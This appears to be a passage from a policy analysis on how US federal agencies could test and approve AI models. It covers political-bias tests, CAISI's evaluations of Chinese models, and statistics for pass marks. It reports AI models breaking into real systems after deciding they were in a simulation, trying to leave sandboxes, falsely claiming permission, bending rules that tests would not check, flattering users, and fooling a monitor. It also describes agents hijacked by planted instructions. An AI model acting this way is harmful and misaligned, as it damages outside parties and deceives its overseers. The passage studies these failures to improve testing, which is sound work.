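One pair proves little, since Heron might write better bullet points next time. Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs and 170 come out even, a score of 85 per cent. The tester should then check which side got the worse answer in the other 30, because the score doesn't show whether Heron is slanted. If the split is 15 to 15, Heron is careless. If the conservative side got the worse answer in 27, Heron is slanted, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided against conservatives about four times in a million.

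### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The table shows the share of pairs graded even-handed for each model, and whether the model ran with a system prompt.

| Model | Even-handed | System prompt |
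|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic's models did not come first in Anthropic's own test, which is mildly reassuring about whether the test favors them. But Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt containing instructions to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 without a system prompt, so the gap between their scores may partly reflect that difference.

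The scores also depend on who grades. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness for 92 per cent of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. Two models that agree are applying the instructions consistently, but they could both miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the model graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

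OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of ChatGPT on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a political opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than the older models. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

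OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show any political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one response in a thousand dealt with politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

The developers designed both tests themselves, choosing the topics and writing the grading instructions. Anthropic published its questions and instructions, so GSA could repeat the test. Both companies tested models from 2025 that they have since replaced, so an agency should ask for newer scores.

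### Political leanings and the user's politics

Outside researchers have more often given models political questionnaires, and most models score on the left. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a 2026 paper, cites a study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real ones and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a negative bias towards right-conservative parties.

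Models' political lean is less stable than these results suggest. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight small open models in 300 configurations. Most leaned left-libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores considerably. Other methods can even reverse how models rank. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports, and Gemini's were closer to right-leaning coverage than the other models' were. On the Political Compass, however, a version of Gemini was among the models furthest to the left.

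That Political Compass result comes from *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), a study of whether models change their political answers to suit the user. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models standard questionnaires, then repeated them with one added sentence in which the user claimed a political identity. On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, they measured how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

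| Who was asking | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models therefore leaned left by default but moved right of centre when the person asking was a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think the default result is partly sycophancy too. When they asked the models who was probably posing the questions, 94 per cent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked what answer that person wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time.

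This is a plausible account, but a model's report about its user may not explain its answers. The default lean could also come from the training data, with sycophancy added on top. Either way, GSA can't predict from a single questionnaire score how the same chatbot will answer a conservative employee and a liberal one. It would have to test with both kinds of user.

Users also reveal their politics without naming a party. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates these cues into loaded terms, premises built into the question, and facts about the user. An employee who asks about the "death tax" has used a loaded term, and one who asks why the "death tax" ruins family farms has also built in a premise. A model can respond to one kind of cue and ignore another, so a test should include all three.

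### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The most developed federal test of political content concerns China. By July 2025, the State and Commerce Departments were using a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to compare Chinese models' answers with Beijing's positions, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). That September, NIST's model-testing office, then called CAISI, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

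Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that CAISI built its own test of Chinese censorship because no standard one existed. The test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI scores a model by the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers align with. For example, an answer that repeated one of a question's four talking points would score 25 per cent.

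CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

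In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. The model aligned with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so an agency that tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because CAISI had since enlarged the question set.

CAISI's 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not report a narrative score. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing models on 50 factual claims that criticise the Chinese government, including the claim that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests on harmless political subjects but only 18 per cent of those involving the critical claims. V4 Pro's compliance rate dropped by 55 percentage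 points, while the rates of ten of the 19 models tested dropped by less than 10.

The security results changed more over time. An agent is hijacked when instructions hidden in an email or document divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure 2025 model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

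GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available attacks never hijacked it, though it was hijacked sooner than closed American models when software kept devising new attacks. It refused most malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent exploit development either. CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

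### Who CAISI compared them with

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece". He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument. He complained that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that the gap might reflect how little safety training open models get rather than where they were made. This is only partly fair, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. But one such model is limited evidence for separating the effect of openness from that of nationality, and GLM-5.2's later results show how much Chinese open models can differ.

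Hartford also objected to CAISI's private questions, which outsiders cannot check, although secrecy stops developers from training on them. His best point is that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The evaluation can show that DeepSeek repeats Beijing's claims more than GPT-5 does, but not that GPT-5 is neutral. As MeriTalk pointed out, CAISI did not test Grok, so the evaluation provides no evidence about it.

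For its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers but tested the American models with their makers' external safeguards switched on. The tests give a reasonable picture of what users of each model would get, but they don't isolate the effect of training.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one version of DeepSeek-R1 answered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects very differently from a group of mostly Western models, while the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The paper acknowledges that a different comparison group could have changed this result. The difference between the two versions is the more useful finding for an agency, because it shows that models with the same name can answer differently.

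### When truth and even-handedness conflict

CAISI treated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives as inaccurate and counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated them. It did not check whether the models gave Beijing's version of Tiananmen equal space. A model would score well on a paired-prompt test, by contrast, if it defended both versions equally well. The government therefore tests for accuracy on Chinese controversies but for balance on many American ones, and a model can't always meet both standards.

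A truthful model asked for the evidence that vaccines cause autism, and separately for the evidence that they don't, will give a much stronger answer to the second request. A grader looking for equal evidence will mark the model down. The same thing happens with a pair of requests about whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election. If the developer then trains the model to raise its score, the model becomes less truthful.

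OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and it does not count factual disagreement as dismissing the user. But someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. This is much harder for the minimum wage than for vaccines, because economists disagree about how many jobs an increase would eliminate and voters disagree about how much those jobs matter.

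Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". At least three conflicting definitions are in use, under which a neutral model treats both sides alike, matches the centre of public opinion, or expresses no views of its own. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, while Anthropic trains Claude to avoid taking sides on subjects such as abortion. The same answer could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

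Measurement can still be useful. GSA could ask a panel with members from both parties to sort questions into settled facts and disputes over values, then test models for accuracy on the first group and even-handedness on the second. The panel would disagree about how to classify some questions, and GSA could report those separately so the public could see which they were.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

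Vought's memo says the aim is reliable output "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the order responded to concerns that models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. The questionnaire studies give those concerns some support, since many models lean left when the user's politics are unknown. A small slant would matter more in government than elsewhere, because the same few models now help draft documents in many agencies, and citizens of every party pay for them.

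Hickok calls the principles "great principles to aim for" but argues that the administration enforces them selectively. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a coalition that told OMB that Grok violated the order. The coalition cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. The government continued to expand its use of Grok. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which suggests that such tests are a poor measure of historical accuracy.

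The more serious worry is that vendors will change their models' answers to please whoever is in office. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality work while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had reported on political bias since February 2025, and the timing doesn't show that it changed Claude's politics. But a company that could lose its federal business over an answer has a reason to make that answer vaguer. The America.gov chatbot began avoiding political questions, which may be an example, though nobody has shown that an official ordered the change.

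Testers could check for this kind of pressure directly by keeping a private set of settled facts and questioning the model about them after every update. Some facts should embarrass the current administration, some its opponents and some nobody. If the model became evasive only about those that embarrass the administration, the agency would have good reason to ask the vendor what had changed.

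## Will a model that passes its tests behave the same way in use?

A test result applies only to the version and configuration of the model that were tested. The model federal employees use may be a newer version or have different instructions or data, and they will use it far more often than the testers did. A model may also behave differently when it concludes that it is being tested. These differences matter most for agents, which can do damage before anyone reads their output.

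### The product employees get

GSA has written suggested prompts that government workers can use to constrain a chatbot's behavior, according to Briefly. The prompts tell the chatbot that it works for a government agency and include the instructions "Never knowingly make false statements or deceive users" and "Remain neutral, factual, and nonpartisan at all times". They also tell it not to recommend particular companies or products, and to redirect requests about controversial topics quickly.

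Lines like these can change a test result. Suppose that without them, Heron, the imaginary chatbot, writes equally good memos for and against a higher minimum wage in a paired-prompt test of political neutrality. With the suggested lines, Heron might redirect both requests. It would still be even-handed, but a labour economist who needed both memos would get neither. A contracting officer who asked which of two bids better met the requirements might also get no answer, because naming one could count as recommending a company.

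The line on false statements covers only what the chatbot "knowingly" gets wrong, so it may not stop a model from guessing or from accepting a user's mistaken premise. The prompts are also only suggestions, so one agency may use all of them and another none. A test that includes them would be a much better guide to the first agency's chatbot than to the second's.

Filters and data can differ between testing and use too. A filter that blocks any mention of explosives makes a model look safer in a test, but it also prevents a customs inspector from using the model to ask about them. If an agency connects Heron to its own files, Heron may quote a manual that the agency replaced last year, even though it passed a test on the current rules. Testers can catch some of these problems by recording the exact model version, system prompt, filters and data sources they used, then repeating a shorter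 test on the finished system.

### Changes after approval

Days after USAi's launch in August 2025, Whitman told FedScoop that "every week you have a new model that is potentially outperforming another". GSA cannot run a full review every week, which helps explain why it approves models in families. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes related models behave alike.

Even two versions of the same model can differ in ways that tests barely detect. In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic described training two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first version's training included impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

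The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the drop was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. Mythos 5 later broke into real computer systems during a security test. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. As with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, the people who tried the model liked it, and the existing tests showed no clear reason to stop.

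A vendor can also change a model's instructions without changing the model, as xAI apparently did with Grok in July 2025. GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change, but an agency that wants to know sooner has to run its own tests. The agency can ask the vendor to keep a fixed version available until it finishes testing.

### Right once and right every time

A score based on one answer per question can hide inconsistency. For example, when GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken one Ukrainian village, the model gave four kinds of answer.

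Two models can get the same score when each question is asked once, yet differ in how consistently they answer. Imagine that two versions of Heron each get 97 per cent on 100 questions. The first always fails the same three questions, while the second has a 3 per cent chance of failing any question on any try. If testers ask every question five times, the first version answers 97 questions correctly on all five tries, and the second about 86 (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

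If a model's errors were confined to certain subjects, an agency could manage them by telling staff which subjects to avoid. Errors that could turn up anywhere are harder to manage. In a benefits office, two applicants with the same facts could get different answers because their caseworkers asked on different days or used slightly different words. Neither caseworker would notice, since each would see only one answer.

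Small error rates matter more when a model works through many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Some agents notice and repair their mistakes, so they may complete the whole task correctly more often than that. Testers can't measure this with single questions, so they need to run whole tasks several times each.

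A tester with a budget for 1,000 answers can ask 1,000 questions once or 200 questions five times each. Asking more questions covers more subjects, but repeating them is probably more useful for an office that makes the same kind of decision every day.

### When a model thinks it is in a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use. Anthropic lists this as one reason testing will become harder as models improve. In Anthropic's own incidents, models used the belief that they were in a test to justify behaving worse, which is a less familiar problem.

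The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used what it obtained to enter a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

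Anthropic accepted that explanation in July but no longer did by September, because of experiments that varied the evidence. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of output from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then restarted the model partway through the incident. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

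Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company suggests that this may happen because much of a model's training takes place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in another one. Anthropic found no single root cause, however.

Researchers then recreated the exercise in a simulation. In every run where a model did serious harm, it treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model stated that the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people or accounts on them as bots or actors. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

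These results are hard to apply to real use because the models in the recreated exercise correctly recognised it as a simulation, and they may be more careful when a system is real. But models don't always distinguish real systems from simulated ones. Researchers showed various models the records of two of the real incidents and asked whether the systems involved were real. Mythos 5.1 classified the systems as real about 65 per cent of the time for one incident and 79 per cent for the other. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so between 0 and about 22 per cent of the time.

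A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its score, so an agency can't correct for it by marking every score down. A better approach is to give the model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and once with details copied from ordinary work. If the model behaves differently, the agency should give more weight to the result from the realistic version. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, but models don't write down everything that influences them.

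A model's behaviour probably differs less between testing and use when the request is routine than when it is dramatic. A request to summarise last year's leave policy looks much the same from a tester as from an employee, while a task that gives an agent an unprotected password and an impossible deadline looks like a test.

### Whether an agent stays within its authority

An agent can describe an agency's rules perfectly and still break them when they get in the way of a task, so testers have to look at its actions. Suppose Heron is an agent that processes invoices and needs a supervisor's approval for any payment over $10,000. The tester gives it a $14,000 invoice marked urgent, makes the supervisor unavailable, and leaves it able to split the invoice into two payments under the limit. An aligned agent stops and reports that it can't finish.

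Testers need a second set of tasks in which the agent has permission to go ahead. Otherwise, an agent that stopped at every difficulty would get a perfect score while doing very little work. Anthropic's worry about laziness in Mythos 5 came from the same trade-off.

Anthropic ran two tests of this kind with an automated auditor, a program that builds scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour from a model. One was the recreated security exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The other used software, data and computer-operations tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. The table shows how often six models failed each test.

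| Model | Did serious harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Serious harm included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the auditor kept trying to provoke misconduct. Nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible in this way. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into the models' exact ranking.

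Even so, the differences are large enough to be a concern if GSA approves models by family. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have the same maker and version number, but their rates of serious harm ranged from 12 to 82 per cent. A good result on one test also did not guarantee a good result on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did serious harm in a third of the security exercises.

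Anthropic argues that such conduct is unlikely in everyday work, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also points out that the models ran without its products' safeguards. Its filters for cyber misuse would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both points are fair, but the sandbox tasks were ordinary technical work, and models crossed the boundary in those too. The faulty internet setting also doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given the model internet access on purpose.

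Another of the four incidents suggests what an agency can do about it. Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions against its assigned target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its task. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Researchers reran parts of that record, both unchanged and with small changes. Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system in about 69 per cent of the unchanged reruns. The rate was almost the same, at 67 per cent, when they added proof that the company had existed for years. It fell to 23 per cent when they added a notice on the system that access was not permitted, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading. It fell to zero when they added a firm note from the operator that access was prohibited.

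None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were off limits, so an agency should state an agent's limits explicitly. Written limits are not enough, because in other Anthropic tests models sometimes reinterpreted an explicit ban, for example by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry was not really "attacking" it. The agency should also withhold the access an agent would need to take actions that are hard to undo.

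The length of the task also matters. The incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, and an agent that behaves well for 20 steps may not do so after 1,800 failures. Anthropic did not anticipate these incidents in its pre-release tests. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that the environment was real with signs that it was simulated. The company has since added such a test and is adapting others to run for thousands of turns.

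### Whether an agent reports honestly

Supervisors often see only an agent's summary of its work, so testers compare the summary with the log of what the agent did. They can give Heron 50 forms to check, make five of them unreadable, and see whether its final report mentions the five. The report is honest enough for a supervisor to rely on if Heron lists the forms it couldn't read, but not if it says it checked all 50 or leaves out how many it checked.

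Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but some of the models' accounts of their own conduct were unreliable. When researchers paused Opus 4.7 and asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. A supervisor who asked only the first question would usually have got the wrong answer, so an honesty test should include specific follow-up questions.

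A model's answers can also depend on who it is told will see them. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. When it was asked right after a crucial step in its own incident whether its reasoning had been biased, it said yes only about 23 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said yes nearly every time when given the same record. That is encouraging, but they were judging another model's actions, which may be easier than admitting their own faults.

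Milder dishonesty seems more relevant to office work. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then justified breaking it. It flagged about 2 per cent of episodes late in Mythos 5's training. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed the rule. An agent with this habit might skip a required search of past contracts if it only has to tick a box on the form.

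### Whether an agent ignores planted instructions

An attacker can try to hijack an agent through any email, bid or web page it reads. For example, a vendor might hide a line in its bid telling an evaluation agent to rank that bid first. The agent should treat the line as part of the bid's text, since the vendor has no authority to give it orders.

Testers check this by giving the agent the same task with a clean document and with one that contains a planted instruction. The agent can fail by obeying the instruction or by abandoning the task as soon as it notices something odd. The second failure is much safer, but it still helps an attacker who only wants to stop the work. Testers should therefore count how often the agent ignores the instruction, finishes the task and tells the user what it found.

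CAISI hijacked GLM-5.2 only with software that kept devising new attacks, so a score based on a fixed list of known attacks is a best case. An agency should test with some attacks the vendor has never seen, hidden in the kinds of documents its staff handle.

### Checking after approval

The cheapest continuing check is to rerun a fixed set of questions whenever the vendor announces a new version, and at regular intervals in case of unannounced changes. A small drop in the score may be due to chance. Suppose Heron gets 470 of 500 questions right at approval and 460 after an update, with 22 answers going from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If the update had made no real difference, chance would produce a split at least that bad about 6 per cent of the time.

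That is suspicious but not conclusive, so the agency should run the set again and read the 22 answers that got worse. If 15 of them concern the same regulation, the agency has found a real problem that barely showed in the total score.

A fixed set of tests covers only the failures someone thought of, so an agency also needs to sample real use. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a reviewer has to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A search can also easily miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. Its first scan covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The company found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, among records that the scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

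Few agencies could do this by hand, so software has to pick out the conversations worth reading. Anthropic tested one such monitor on its incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning made it seem that nothing real was at stake. When researchers hid the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In another incident, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had mentioned the harm in its reasoning. An agency that uses a monitor should run it both with and without the reasoning.

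Sycophancy often doesn't show in a single conversation, so the agency should also take a sample of real questions, reverse the user's stated opinion and ask again.

User reports cost less than either method and reveal different problems. Staff complain about refusals, slow answers and obvious mistakes, but they seldom report an answer that flattered them. A rise in approval after an update may therefore mean the model has improved or has become more agreeable. The agency should rerun its sycophancy test to find out which.

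### What GSA says it does

GSA describes several kinds of continued checking in its compliance plan. Its oversight bodies require performance monitoring and periodic human review for production systems, as well as the yearly renewal. USAi collects telemetry (automatic records of how people and software use it) to detect bias, anomalies and gradual changes in performance, known as drift. Agencies can run standard sets of tests on USAi's console and export the results. According to GSA's account of the data it gathers, the platform also records users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and any comments they add.

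The rules for GSA's own systems are stricter. In a directive on its use of AI, GSA (2025) requires the owner of each system to register any significant modification with the AI Safety Team. The team helps monitor systems and can recommend that GSA correct or shut down one that fails to meet standards. This should work well when GSA makes the change, but if a vendor changes a hosted model, the system's owner may not know to register it.

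Monitoring is least settled for generative AI, the kind that most employees use. GSA's compliance plan, last updated in May 2026, says the agency is still "evaluating continuous monitoring and evaluation processes and tools for generative AI". In October, Palmer said he was working on standardising telemetry, FedScoop reported. Until that work is finished, agencies' figures may not be comparable.

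GSA also can't see how other agencies' employees use USAi. Its chief information officer, David Shive, said in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) that each agency gets its own copy of the platform, with its telemetry kept separate from GSA. This protects confidential work and leaves each agency in charge of its own risks. But if 25 agencies each see the same odd answer four times, each may dismiss it as a fluke, even though together they have 100 cases. They could share counts and descriptions of faults without sharing conversations.

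NIST may be able to help with the measurements. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promises guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. These tools would be especially useful to small agencies, which are unlikely to have anyone who could design a monitoring programme.

When checks reveal a serious fault, the agency has to be able to withdraw the model. Under GSA's procedure for its own high-impact systems, the governance board issues a termination order, staff revoke access and secure the data, and a response team reviews what happened. The new contract clause lets the government suspend a language model at any time. For a chatbot on USAi, staff could switch to another vendor's model the same day. An agency that has built its software around one model can't switch as easily unless it has already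 tested a replacement.

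## What should a model have to pass to be approved for general federal use?

An approving body needs a rule for turning test scores into an approval decision, and that rule can matter as much as the scores. Whitman said in 2025 that a safety board would decide whether each model met GSA's standards, but he gave no pass mark. OMB doesn't set one either, since for an ordinary chatbot it mainly requires agencies to collect documents and add contract terms.

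### One set of scores, two different winners

In this hypothetical example, GSA has put Heron and one rival through five tests. Each invented score is the percentage of trials in which the model did what it should.

| Test | Minimum | Heron | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests, with the vendor's protections on | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Refuses harmful requests, with no system prompt or filters | 90 | 60 | 91 |
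| Helps with harmless requests that sound alarming | 90 | 97 | 91 |
| Keeps correct answers when a user objects | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Admits when it doesn't know | 75 | 98 | 78 |
| Average of the five | | 90 | 88 |

Heron is excellent in four areas but dangerous in one, while its rival is never outstanding but has no serious weakness. Which model GSA approves depends on the approval rule it uses.

| Rule | Heron | Rival |
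|---|---|---|
| An average of at least 90 | Approved | Rejected |
| The best average on offer | Approved | Rejected |
| Every minimum met | Rejected | Approved |
| Every minimum met, testing only the protected product | Approved | Approved |
| A separate verdict for each way of supplying the model | Approved as a chatbot, rejected for agencies' own software | Approved for both |

If approval depends on an average score, a model can offset a dangerous weakness with unrelated strengths. Heron's answers acknowledge gaps in its knowledge, but that doesn't protect anyone from the malicious code it will write. Setting a separate minimum for each test prevents this, but makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. A model with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has about a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. GSA could reduce this risk by setting few minimums and,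 after a narrow failure, adding more questions and counting all the results together.

It would be better to hold every model to the same fixed minimums than to approve models by comparing them with their rivals. Under a comparison, a poor model could be approved because the others were worse, and a model could lose its approval just because a competitor improved. Comparison should be used once, to set the minimums at levels that several current models already reach. It is useful for this because nobody knows how much sycophancy an office can tolerate, but anyone can see that one model is worse than another. It also avoids impossible standards. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four products they tried, so a rule that no attacker may ever succeed would leave agencies without a chatbot.

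GSA can decide separately whether to approve a model for each way it is supplied: as a locked chatbot whose protections staff can't change, as a service that agencies' own software calls, or as an agent with tools. It can't make a separate decision for every task in general federal use.

This also settles most of the argument about whether to test the bare model. If a vendor sells only a locked chatbot, approval should depend on the score with protections, and the bare score helps evaluators judge what would happen if a filter failed. If agencies can call the model directly, the bare score has to count toward approval. Heron's maker could still win full approval by building the protective prompt into every version it sells.

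### How many trials a verdict needs

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still comply with some later. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. If staff send 1,000 risky requests a month, that rate would mean about ten failures.

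| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures if staff send 1,000 risky requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a month |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a month |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 1 a year |

A short test that allows no failures also rejects good models. A model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time meets a 1 per cent limit, but it would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. With 3,000 trials, GSA could accept up to 20 failures and be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. The same model would then pass about 92 per cent of the time, so vendors of good models should want longer tests.

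The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what staff will send. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. Testing with single requests, however many, can't show how well a model will resist someone who keeps trying.

Asking the same question again can also change the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. They then generated 10,000 answers to each request using the usual random sampling.

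| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On one try, Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B, but over many tries the gap is much larger. Some of the increase in recorded failures may be false alarms, because another model graded the answers. Over that many tries, a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would make a safe model appear to fail on about 63 per cent of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests this grader made such mistakes less often. If it made them equally often for every model, false alarms could explain at most about 18 percentage points of any model's result.

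Few testers can generate 10,000 answers to every request, so Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate rare failures with fewer answers. They made an unsafe version of each model, which often gives harmful answers, by shifting the model's activations in a direction linked to compliance. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version. An answer the original is 1,000 times less likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. The original's estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers.

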